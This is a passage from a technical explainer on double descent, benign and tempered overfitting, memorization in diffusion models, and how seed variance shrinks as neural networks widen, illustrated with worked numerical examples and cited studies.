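The peak moved toward larger models whenever the training set became harder to fit, as with wrong labels, more examples, or data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Combining the votes of five networks, each trained on its own set of noisy labels, reduced test error most near the threshold, as expected if variance causes the peak, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

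Later experiments found that the peak appears less consistently than the second descent. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that fully connected networks trained on 10,000 MNIST images had a test error of 4.6% at the threshold and 3.1% with 93 times as many parameters as needed. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, test error peaked at 8 channels and then fell to 28% at 4.15 million parameters. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) found only part of the double-descent curve on MNIST: test error fell steadily as width increased beyond the threshold. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concluded that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning and that wrong labels make it stronger.

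Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as one way of making a task harder for a given kind of network, and think the peak is not fundamentally about wrong labels. Hastie and colleagues' formula for missing features supports this view, because the part of the signal the model cannot express adds to σ² in the variance term, so a peak appears even if every label is correct. This could explain why clean labels produced a peak on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, but not on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000.

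Heavy label noise can also reverse the second descent. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough noise relative to the number of examples, test loss rises again at large widths, which they called the "final ascent".

### Longer training and more data

Whether training reaches an exact fit depends on more than model size. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero training error. This number depends on the network, the optimizer, the training time and the labels. They hypothesize that increasing it reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may increase test error when the two are about equal. They admit that the hypothesis is informal,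 since it doesn't specify how far above or below is enough.

According to the hypothesis, a large network should pass through the threshold during a single run, because longer training lets it fit more examples. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues observed this "epoch-wise" double descent in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The test error of large networks fell, rose as the networks began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. Medium-sized networks barely reached an exact fit by the end of training, and their error followed the classical U shape, so stopping them early worked best. The smallest networks improved throughout training.

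However, training time does not seem to affect test error in quite the same way as model size. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found that suitable changes to training can eliminate epoch-wise double descent, and that it occurs only with a certain amount of label noise, a condition the hypothesis does not include.

Adding examples can also bring an overparameterized model to its threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studied this effect with the number of features fixed. For a linear model with 200 isotropic features and the same signal and noise as in the table, γ is 2 and the excess risk is 3.5 with 100 examples. With 182 examples, γ is 1.1 and the risk is about 10.5, three times as high. With 400 examples, the risk falls to 1. The extra examples between 100 and 182 contain useful information, but they also remove most of the model's freedom to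 fit the noise with small weights.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers on 4,000 or 18,000 pairs of sentences and found that, for some model sizes, the smaller training set gave better translations. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four times as much data did not help within a range of model sizes. Outside this range, more data reduced test error as usual.

### Smoother functions and fewer effective parameters

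Variance explains the second descent in linear models. To find out what changes in neural networks, researchers have measured how the learned function behaves near the training points and on new inputs.

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) tested the common view that an overparameterized model follows the true pattern almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each wrongly labelled point. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 20% of the training images, and measured how quickly the loss changed as they altered each training image slightly, for example by removing fine detail. The loss was most sensitive to these changes in networks near the threshold, which had 15 channels in the first layer, and became much less sensitive as width increased to 64 channels.

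This flattening also happened around wrongly labelled images, which contradicts the picture of narrow spikes. The widest networks confidently gave the wrong label to a whole neighbourhood of slightly altered images. Confidence explains part of the flatness, because the loss hardly changes while a network is nearly certain of the label. But the networks also kept predicting the training label across the neighbourhood, so the regions they assigned to each label were larger too.

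This kind of smoothness helps only if the training labels are mostly correct. In a second experiment, Gamba and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Test error showed double descent on the other 80 classes but not on the corrupted ones, although the networks became smoother around both groups. When every label in CIFAR-10 was random, wider networks were again smoother, but their test accuracy stayed close to chance.

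A different measure counts the parameters that a model effectively uses. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, started from the fact that many models predict a weighted sum of the training labels,

*s*₁(*x*)*y*₁ + … + *s*ₙ(*x*)*y*ₙ.

The effective number of parameters on a set of inputs can be defined as *n* times the average of *s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ² over those inputs, where *n* is the number of training examples and *s*ᵢ is the coefficient on the *i*-th training label in the prediction. With 100 examples, a method that copies the label of the nearest example has 100 effective parameters, and one that averages the four nearest labels has 100 × 4 × (1/4)² = 25. For ordinary linear regression below the threshold, the effective number on the training inputs equals the actual number of weights.

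A model that fits every training label exactly has *n* effective parameters on the training inputs, but it may have far fewer on new inputs. With isotropic features, the number on new inputs is *n* times the variance in the table. For 100 examples, it is 100, 900, 1,000, 100 and 11 as γ rises from 0.5 to 10. The model with 11 effective parameters on new inputs has 1,000 weights.

Curth and colleagues recalculated the 2018 results of Belkin and colleagues for decision trees, boosting and random features. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, measured on new inputs, double descent disappeared and the curves had the familiar U shape.

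Curth and colleagues also showed that these experiments had increased the number of parameters in two different ways. In the experiment with trees, Belkin and colleagues first grew a single tree until it fit the training data as closely as it could, then averaged more and more such trees. Test error peaked where they switched from growing one tree to averaging several. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

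Linear regression has a similar switch. Up to *n* features, each new feature gives the model another direction in which to fit the labels. Beyond *n*, the model still fits only *n* directions, and further features just change those directions. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects and produced curves with several peaks, as well as a second descent in models that never fit their training data exactly. The second descent therefore doesn't require interpolation, although the two usually occur together when the model is a minimum-norm solution.

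Their analysis did not include neural networks trained end to end. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended it to such networks by treating each small training step as approximately linear and adding up the steps. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width increased beyond the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. The approximation is accurate only for small learning rates, and it takes so much computation that the measurement would be hard to repeat on very large networks.

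Wilson also reports that models in the second descent can be more compressible as they get larger. All of this is evidence that added capacity can make the learned function less complex where it matters for prediction. But a low effective number of parameters means only that the prediction is insensitive to label noise. For example, the linear model with 11 effective parameters has an excess risk of 4.61, barely better than always predicting zero.

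### Regularization removes the peak

Most of these experiments trained for a very long time without explicit regularization. In the isotropic model, Hastie and colleagues proved that ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every model size. The best penalty is λ = σ²γ/*r*², which gives the following excess risks for the earlier example:

| γ | Minimum-norm solution | Ridge regression with the best penalty |
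|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The penalty removes the peak. Near the threshold, it prevents the very large weights that an exact fit would need and cuts the excess risk by about 80%. At γ = 10 it makes almost no difference, because the minimum-norm solution already has small weights. The penalty also prevents extra data from increasing the risk. With the number of features fixed, adding examples lowers γ, and the risk in the last column keeps falling as γ decreases.

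Early stopping usually has the same effect in neural networks. In Nakkiran and colleagues' 2019 experiments, double descent mostly disappeared when they stopped each run at its best point. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where some of the peak remained. Belkin and colleagues suggest that early stopping and explicit regularization are among the reasons so few people had noticed double descent before. The peak is also narrow, so researchers who try only a few model sizes can easily miss it.

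Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that double descent has little direct practical relevance. They note that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision Transformers. They argue that researchers should stop treating it as a puzzle that needs its own solution and instead use it to test broader theories of deep learning. They also say it has already prompted useful work on memorization, benign overfitting and how to measure complexity.

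This is a strong argument against treating the peak as typical of deep learning. A developer who regularizes well has little reason to worry that a slightly larger model will suddenly be much worse. The absence of a peak in studies of large models is weaker evidence about overparameterization, because a model that doesn't come close to fitting its training data exactly never reaches the interpolation threshold.

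The argument does not affect the finding that models far beyond the threshold can predict well without a penalty. That finding does not depend on the peak, which did not appear in Neyshabur and colleagues' 2014 experiments. The classical expectation that such models will predict badly is wrong with or without regularization.

Even without the peak, a larger model can do worse. In the last table, the excess risk rises with every increase in γ even under the best penalty, because the additional features only spread the same signal across more of them. The excess risk falls with γ when a few hidden factors lie behind all the features. Zhao also points out that double descent in general does not imply that a larger model will always generalize better.

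## When fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm

Far beyond the interpolation threshold, a model still fits every wrong label in its training data. This overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows. In regression, the best achievable error is the noise variance σ², because the noise in new labels can't be predicted. Overfitting is therefore benign when the excess risk, which is the test error minus σ², goes to zero.

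### A smooth function with narrow spikes

One method that can overfit benignly predicts a weighted average of the training labels, weighting each example by an inverse power of its distance from the new input. At a training input the distance is zero, so that example's weight is infinite and the method returns its noisy label exactly. A short distance away, the weight is spread over many examples and their noise averages out. With a suitable power, the prediction follows the true pattern almost everywhere, with a narrow spike at each noisy label.

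Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, describe several predictors that fit noisy labels exactly as the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise and does little harm to predictions elsewhere. They conjecture that deep networks can be split in the same way.

In low dimensions, the spikes have to be narrow. Suppose a smooth function passes through *n* noisy labels. Near each label it is wrong by about the size of the noise, over a region covering roughly 1/*n* of the input space. Together these regions cover a constant share of the space, so more data do not reduce the error. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a theorem for any fixed number of dimensions. If a function fits the training labels more closely than the noise level and is not much spikier than the minimum-norm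 fit, its excess risk is at least a constant times σ². The paper also proved similar results for infinitely wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime.

Adding a tiny, fast oscillation of about 0.014 sin(100*x* + π/4) to the ReLU can let a network fit noisy labels exactly and still generalize well. A 2023 experiment compared networks with 20,000 hidden units, trained on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network generalized badly, while the modified one fit every point and came close to the best achievable test error. Removing the oscillation after training, with the weights unchanged, eliminated the spikes in the learned function and left its smooth part.

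Ordinary networks don't seem to form such spikes by themselves. In the experiments by Gamba and colleagues described earlier, wider networks became smoother around wrongly labelled images.

### A few strong directions and very many weak ones

In high dimensions, the minimum-norm solution can absorb noise in this way without any special design. Suppose each input has a few strong features that determine the label and thousands of weak ones unrelated to it. Let the matrices *S* and *N* hold the strong and weak features of the training inputs, with weights *u* and *v*. An exact fit requires *Su* + *Nv* = *y*, so *Nv* must equal the error *e* = *y* − *Su* that remains after fitting the strong features. The smallest *v* that satisfies this has squared length *e*ᵀ(*NN*ᵀ)⁻¹*e*.

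The entries of *NN*ᵀ are dot products between the weak parts of the training inputs. With very many weak features, the weak parts of different inputs are nearly at right angles, and they all have about the same squared length *g*. The matrix is then close to *g* times the identity, and the squared length of *v* is about ‖*e*‖²/*g*. Minimizing the total norm therefore amounts to minimizing

‖*y* − *Su*‖²/*g* + ‖*u*‖²,

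which is ridge regression on the strong features. Nobody added a penalty, but the strong weights come out as if someone had, and the weak weights fit the rest. Bartlett and colleagues call this self-induced regularization. It comes from the data, whereas the preference for a small norm comes from gradient descent.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this arrangement makes overfitting benign. Take the directions along which the inputs vary independently, and let *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ ≥ … be the variances along them. For the directions after the *k*th, they define two effective ranks:

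*r*ₖ = (*s*ₖ₊₁ + *s*ₖ₊₂ + …) / *s*ₖ₊₁

*R*ₖ = (*s*ₖ₊₁ + *s*ₖ₊₂ + …)² / (*s*ₖ₊₁² + *s*ₖ₊₂² + …)

The first rank is the total variance left after removing *k* directions, divided by the largest variance left in any single direction. The second measures how many directions share the remaining variance fairly evenly. If *m* directions remain with equal variance, both ranks equal *m*. If a few directions have most of the variance, both ranks are small.

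Let *K* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ is at least a certain constant times *n*. This splits the directions into *K* strong ones and a long tail of weak ones. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, unless *K* is a sizeable fraction of *n*, the noise adds an excess risk within a constant factor of

σ² (*K*/*n* + *n*/*R*_K).

The first term is the usual error from estimating *K* weights from *n* examples. The second is the error from noise stored in the weak directions. Recovering the true weights also requires the total variance to be small compared with *n*, so *r*₀/*n* must be small. Overfitting is benign if *r*₀/*n*, *K*/*n* and *n*/*R*_K all go to zero as *n* grows.

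This worked example has *n* = 100 training examples, noise variance σ² = 1, and five strong directions, each with variance 1 and true weight 1. The table varies the weak directions. It uses a standard approximation given in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026). If *s*ᵢ is the variance in direction *i*, κ is the number for which the fractions *f*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + κ) add up to *n*. Each *f*ᵢ is the share of the true weight that the model learns in direction *i*, as in ridge regression with penalty κ. If *F* is the sum of the squares of these fractions, noise contributes σ²*F*/(*n* − *F*) to the excess risk.

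| Weak directions | Variance of each | *r*₀ | *R*₅ | Excess risk from noise | Excess risk from missed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 6 | 10,000 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 6 | 200 | 1.00 | under 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,005 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.17 |

The first covariance meets the condition, with *K* = 5 and *K*/*n* + *n*/*R*_K = 0.05 + 0.01, which agrees with the table. Someone who knew which five features mattered could run an ordinary regression on them alone and get an excess risk of about 0.05, so fitting all the noise adds only about 0.01.

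The second covariance has the same total variance in the tail but spreads it over only 200 directions. The weak parts of different inputs overlap, so fitting the noise in one input's label affects the predictions for others. In the third covariance, there are enough weak directions, but they have too much variance. They act like a ridge penalty of about 10, so the model learns only 9% of each true weight and does little better than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 5.

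In the first case, fitting the noise changes predictions much less at new inputs than at training inputs. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 1, and the dot product between two different weak parts is typically about ±0.01. If the strong weights' prediction at a training input differs from the label by 1, the weak weights add the whole 1. At a new input, they add only about ±0.1, the sum of a hundred contributions of about ±0.01 with random signs.

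Many natural covariances fail the condition however many directions they have. If the variances fall like 1/*i*², the variance left after *k* directions is about 1/*k*, so *r*ₖ is about *k*. It reaches a multiple of *n* only when *k* does, so *K*/*n* never shrinks. For a fixed covariance with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues found that the variances must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Among variances of the form 1/(*i*^α ln^β(*i* + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 qualify. The condition is much easier to meet if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than *n*, because a small amount of equal variance in every direction is then enough, even if the rest of the variance falls very quickly.

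Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) give a more familiar example in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, where they fit a curve to noisy points with Legendre polynomials. Higher-degree Legendre polynomials are smaller on average, so they need larger coefficients to have the same effect. The minimum-norm fit therefore captures what it can with low degrees and uses high degrees mostly for the leftover noise. Once the model had many more polynomials than points, its test error hardly depended on how many polynomials it had.

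The condition can also be fragile. Imanov and colleagues constructed a change to the covariance that becomes negligible relative to the whole matrix as *n* grows, but still raises the excess risk due to noise from zero to about 0.17σ². The effect depends on how many variances cross κ, the boundary between directions the model mostly learns and those it mostly ignores. Adding a few new directions changes little, even if they are very strong.

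### Most ordinary networks are tempered

Overfitting can be harmful without being catastrophic. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three outcomes as the training set grows.

| Outcome | Limit of the test error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best achievable error | The inverse-distance average described above |
| Tempered | Worse than the best achievable, but finite and better than guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
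| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, no better than guessing in classification | A polynomial with as many coefficients as points |

Overfitting is tempered when a method copies the label of the nearest training point, because that label may itself be wrong. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the method misclassifies about 10% of new inputs, and more data does not lower that rate.

Mallinar and colleagues calculated how much label noise raises the test error of linear models, using an approximation from statistical physics that matched their simulations. If the variances fall like *i*^(−α) with α above 1, the test error of the minimum-norm solution approaches ασ², where σ² is the noise variance. In the failing example with 1/*i*², the error therefore approaches 2σ², twice the best achievable error. For very wide ReLU networks in the lazy regime with *d*-dimensional inputs, α is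 (*d* + 1)/*d*, so the excess risk approaches σ²/*d*. The theorem by Haas and colleagues, published a year later, confirmed that the excess risk does not vanish in a fixed dimension.

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues also trained a large ResNet to classify CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Once the network fit every label, each extra percentage point of wrong labels added roughly one percentage point of error on correctly labelled test images, and this extra error persisted as the training set grew. Even when the correct answer was the same for every input, their three-layer network, which fit a small share of wrong labels, did not learn to give that answer everywhere.

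When Mallinar and colleagues stopped training early, similar networks came close to benign behaviour. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the test error of early-stopped ResNets approached zero as the training set grew, despite considerable label noise. In a regression experiment, test error was nearly optimal early in training and began to rise when the training error fell below the noise variance, the point at which a network must start fitting noise. They used only data sets of moderate size and left open whether some tasks produce benign or catastrophic overfitting in deep networks.

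### Theorems about networks, attention and other optimizers

Proofs of benign overfitting for networks usually assume that the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. The standard setting is classification, where each input is the sum of a signal vector, whose sign depends on the class, and a random vector drawn for that input.

Even a linear classifier can fit wrong labels exactly with little harm to its predictions. Suppose it has 100 training inputs in 100,000 dimensions, ten of them wrongly labelled. Each input is the sum of a signal vector, whose sign depends on the true class, and its own random vector. The signal has squared length 5 and each random vector has squared length 1,000. One step of gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its training label. The signal enters this sum 90 times with the right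 sign and ten times with the wrong one, so it contributes 80 × 5 = 400 to a new input's score in the correct direction. Chance overlaps between the vectors add only about ±36. For a wrongly labelled training input, the signal still contributes 400 toward the true class, but the input's own random vector contributes 1,000 toward the wrong label. The classifier therefore fits all 100 training labels and almost never errs on new inputs.

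This depends on the random vectors being nearly at right angles. If they had the same lengths in only 1,000 dimensions, their overlaps would be about ±360, and the classifier would misclassify roughly one in seven new inputs.

According to Mallinar and colleagues, a 2022 theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that a two-layer network can fit noisy labels exactly and still come close to the best test error on certain distributions, if the number of examples is at most on the order of the number of dimensions.

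Other work has studied attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reviews several results. Frei and Vardi, for example, found that simplified transformers without the usual nonlinearities can overfit benignly under certain conditions, and Jiang and colleagues clarified what separates benign from harmful overfitting in vision transformers.

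The choice of norm also matters, because different optimizers favour different norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study linear regression with a few strong features and *M* weak ones of variance *s*. For the Euclidean norm, overfitting is benign if *sM* ≪ *n* ≪ *M*. For the ℓ∞ norm, which Adam favours in some settings, their theorem requires *sM*² ≪ *n*. The first covariance in the table easily satisfies the Euclidean condition, with *sM* = 1, but its *sM*² of 10,000 is too large for the theorem to guarantee benign overfitting under ℓ∞.

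Fitting noisy labels exactly with the smallest ℓ1 norm can provably be harmful. When each feature takes one of two opposite values, the excess risk can grow like σ² log *n*. Small initial weights can produce a preference for sparse weights, which is a drawback here because noise must be spread over many features to be harmless.

Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, compare gradient descent with the exact version of Muon. Each input is a matrix containing a signal shared by its class and a random "shortcut" that, like a single altered pixel in an image, is useful only for memorizing that example. In simulations with 100 examples and nearly half the labels wrong, both optimizers fit every label after one step. When all the shortcuts shared a direction, as if the altered pixel always lay in the same column, exact Muon classified new inputs almost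 perfectly and gradient descent did little better than guessing. When the shortcuts pointed in different directions, gradient descent did much better. They also proved that a single step of exact Muon can fit all the labels and generalize well, but that further training can make the classifier substantially worse.

These settings differ greatly from ordinary practice. CIFAR-10, for example, has far more training images than dimensions, and real images don't consist of one signal plus independent noise. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply even to networks in the lazy regime, because the features of such networks do not vary independently as the proof requires. Lavie and colleagues note that deep networks often generalize even when the conditions in theorems about training them do not hold. The theorems show that a model can fit noise and still predict well,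 but experiments suggest that ordinary networks manage this only partly.

### Diffusion models memorize their training images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, developers add noise to real images and have a network predict that noise, which is a regression problem with squared loss. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found that larger diffusion models overfit harmfully, contrary to what benign overfitting in other settings might suggest.

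If the training set contains a single image, the network with the lowest training loss moves every noisy input back to that image, as if the input were a corrupted copy of it. With several images, it moves the input toward a blend of the closest ones, which is usually just the nearest image when there is little noise. A network that fits the training data well therefore reproduces the training images.

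Training repeats each image many times with different noise, about 2,000 times in some well-known models. With *n* images and *m* noise samples for each, the test loss in Urfin and colleagues' random-feature model starts to rise when the model's size is about *n* and peaks at about *nm*. Beyond the peak, the loss falls again but stays above its earlier minimum. The variance shrinks, as in ordinary double descent, while the bias keeps growing. Implicit regularization still works as usual, but among the models that fit the data, it favours those closest to the memorizing solution.

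Urfin and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on up to 8,192 small photographs of faces. With the right regularization, large models were still the best choice. The largest networks, when stopped early, did better than unregularized networks of any size. The harm therefore came from fitting the training data too closely, and extra capacity helped when training stopped before that happened.

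### The exceptions stay in the model

Even when overfitting is benign, the model still gives the wrong answer at every mislabelled training input. The inverse-distance average does this however much data it has. These mistakes barely raise test error, because a random new input almost never lands on one of the narrow spikes around those inputs.

An adversary can cause errors by changing an input in the sensitive directions. In the first covariance of the table, the weak weights together have a length of about 10. The weak features of a random new input have a total length of about 1 but shift the prediction by only about 0.1. However, changing these features by a length of just 0.2 in the direction of the weak weights shifts the prediction by about 2, twice the standard deviation of the label noise. The correct answer doesn't depend on the weak features, so it stays the same.

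*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) found a similar gap in a linear model with no label noise. Learning the signal from limited examples leaves a residue of irrelevant features in the weights. This residue affects predictions on random test inputs only through its average squared size, but an adversary can exploit its full length. A model can therefore reach a low test error with fewer examples than it needs to become robust.

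Exact fits can use data inefficiently. With 50,000 irrelevant features and a signal of variance 100, the minimum-norm fit needs 500 examples to cut test error to a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The best combination of the training inputs needs about 15, but its predictions overshoot the training labels instead of matching them exactly.

Training on deliberately perturbed inputs may reduce this sensitivity. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) bounds the test error of a simplified transformer on both clean and perturbed inputs. The result requires that the perturbations be small relative to the signal and that the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio be at least some constant. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1, the number of examples must be at least on the order of 100.

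Extra capacity alone would not remove the sensitivity in the linear example. Suppose we replace the 10,000 weak directions with a million that have the same total variance. The disturbance at a random new input falls from about 0.1 to 0.01, but the weak weights still have a length of about 10, because that length depends on how much noise they have to fit and on the total variance of the weak directions. Adding weak directions therefore reduces the effect of wrong labels on typical predictions, but the model still returns every wrong training label.

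## Whether wider networks trained from different seeds learn the same function

If extra capacity let training end at a wider range of exact fits to the training data, we might expect wider networks to disagree more from one seed to the next. The most direct check is to train several networks of each width on the same data with different seeds and compare their predictions on new inputs.

To measure the disagreement between runs with different seeds, we average their predictions at each test input and take the squared distance of each run's prediction from that average. We call the mean of these squared distances over runs and inputs the seed variance. It is zero only if every run gives the same output on every test input.

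Comparing weights does not show whether two runs learned the same function, because different weights can compute the same function. Comparing average accuracy is not enough either. Two classifiers that each get 90% of 1,000 test images right may make the same 100 mistakes, or they may make their mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 200 of them.

### Seed variance falls as networks widen

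Predictions vary with the training set as well as the seed, and Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) separated the two sources of variance in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. At each width, they trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, using ten seeds on each of ten resampled training sets. The total variance is the average variance across seeds on a fixed training set plus the variance across training sets of the seed-averaged prediction.

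Once the networks were overparameterized, variance across seeds fell steadily with width on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Variance across training sets rose slowly with width and then levelled off. In another 2018 experiment, Neal and colleagues fitted networks to 80 examples from a noisy sine wave, and the 100 learned curves became more alike as the width grew from 15 units to 10,000. They did not find the same trend when they varied depth.

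In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) worked out how fast the disagreement between seeds should shrink as networks get wider. Their argument uses the tangent kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′), which measures how much a small training step on the input *x*′ changes the output at *x*. Because the kernel is a sum of contributions from many randomly initialized units, it differs from one seed to the next by an amount proportional to 1/√*h* in a network with *h* units per layer. The kernel governs training in a very wide network, so the trained outputs should differ by a similar amount, and doubling the width should halve their variance across seeds.

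Geiger and colleagues related seed variance to test error by considering how far a change of seed moves the decision boundary. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line with density 1, the best boundary is at 0, and the probability of the positive class near it is ½ + *x*. Moving the boundary to a small distance δ assigns the less likely class to the inputs in between. This raises the probability of error by 2*x* for an input at *x*, which averages δ over the interval, so the total extra error is δ². A shift of 0.1 adds one percentage point of error, and a shift of 0.05 adds a quarter of a point. The extra error of a typical run is therefore proportional to seed variance, provided that the average boundary is close to the best one.

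The number of parameters *N* in these networks grows like *h*², so output differences should shrink like *N*^(−1/4) and the extra error like *N*^(−1/2). In 2019, Geiger and colleagues tested these predictions by training 20 networks of each size to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten numbers. Seed variance peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell roughly as predicted. When they fitted the exponent, the extra error fell like *N*^(−0.42).

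The theory also includes a correction proportional to *N*^(−3/4). With the fitted constants, it cancels about three quarters of the main term at 10,000 parameters and about a quarter at a million. The experiments clearly show that seed variance falls as *N* grows, but they give only a rough estimate of the exponent.

### Averaging several networks has a similar effect

The average squared error of networks trained from different seeds equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance across seeds. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two networks predict 0.7 and 1.1. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Their mean prediction, 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01, and the remaining 0.04 is the variance between the two predictions.

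Averaging the predictions of *n* independent runs divides the seed variance by *n*. If widening a network by a factor of *n* does the same, the average of 20 networks with 100 units per layer should have about as much seed variance as one network with 2,000. The 20 narrow networks also have fewer weights in total. The number of weights between two adjacent hidden layers is the square of the width, which gives 200,000 across the 20 narrow networks and four million in the wide one.

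If width helps only by reducing seed variance, the average of many networks should do equally well at every width beyond the interpolation threshold. On the digits, Geiger and colleagues found that the average of 20 networks had nearly the same test error at all these widths.

Their 2019 results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were more complicated. Networks slightly larger than the threshold, with 40 to 64 filters per layer, had average accuracies between 67% and 72%. Averaging the outputs of 20 of them raised accuracy to between 80.5% and 80.7%. A single network of the largest width, 2,048 filters, reached only about 77.5%. Lower seed variance cannot explain why the widest networks were less accurate than the averaged narrow ones, so width must also have changed the average function.

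A follow-up, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, offers an explanation. With the usual scaling, widening a network also moves it toward the lazy regime, where convolutional networks tend to perform less well. When Geiger and colleagues adjusted the scale of the output to keep the regime fixed, the error of the averaged networks hardly depended on width and seed variance fell as 1/*h* in both regimes. They ran most of these tests on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images in two classes. Increasing the number of hidden layers from three to nine made single networks worse but barely affected the averaged networks, which suggests that depth increases seed variance.

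### Part of the random initial function can survive

In the infinitely wide lazy limit, the kernel is the same for every seed, yet two runs can still disagree. With squared loss and training to an exact fit, the trained function is

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ (*y* − *f*₀(*X*)).

Here *f*₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, *X* is the list of training inputs and *y* is the list of their labels. *K*(*x*, *X*) is the row of kernel values between the new input *x* and each training input, and *K*(*X*, *X*) is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The formula is the earlier one for a linear model, *w* = *w*₀ + *X*⁺(*y* − *Xw*₀), with the gradients of the output as features.

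At a training input the formula returns the label exactly. Elsewhere the prediction includes

*f*₀(*x*) − *K*(*x*, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *f*₀(*X*),

which is what remains of the initial function after training has corrected it at the training inputs. It differs between seeds, and adding width does not remove it.

Suppose the only training input is *x*₁, with label 1, and the kernel is 1 between *x*₁ and itself and 0.6 between *x*₁ and a new input *x*. The prediction at *x* is 0.6 + *f*₀(*x*) − 0.6*f*₀(*x*₁). If the initial outputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is larger than the 0.6 learned from the label. Making the initial outputs ten times smaller reduces this standard deviation to 0.08.

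Another remedy is to subtract *f*₀ from the network's output during both training and use, as Geiger and colleagues did in the follow-up. Subtracting it made no qualitative difference in their 2019 experiments. Training on more inputs corrects *f*₀ in more places, and they judged what remained of it negligible because their training set was large.

Neal and colleagues proved that seed variance vanishes as a model grows. This is consistent with the formula because their proof assumes a limit on how sharply the output can depend on the weights, which in effect keeps the initial output small. In their linear example, each of *N* initial weights has variance 1/*N*. Seed variance at an input *x* is then the squared length of the part of *x* at right angles to all the training inputs, divided by *N*. If *x* keeps the same length as *N* grows, seed variance goes to zero. But if every new feature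 has variance 1, as in the earlier linear model, extra features lengthen the part of *x* at right angles to the training inputs. With 100 training examples, seed variance is then about 0.5 for 200 features and 0.99 for 10,000.

In the feature-learning limit, the initial function shrinks to zero as width grows, without any special correction. Suppose each hidden unit contributes an independent random amount with standard deviation 1 to the initial output. The lazy scaling divides the sum by √*h*, so its standard deviation stays 1 at every width. The feature-learning scaling divides by *h*, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. Because the output starts so small, the units have to change substantially and in a coordinated way to fit the labels.

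An infinitely wide network of this kind can be described by the distribution of its units' weights, which changes during training according to a deterministic equation. Two seeds give two samples from the same initial distribution, so in the limit both networks learn the same function. At finite widths, sampling error makes the learned function vary between seeds, with variance proportional to 1/*h*, consistent with the follow-up's measurements.

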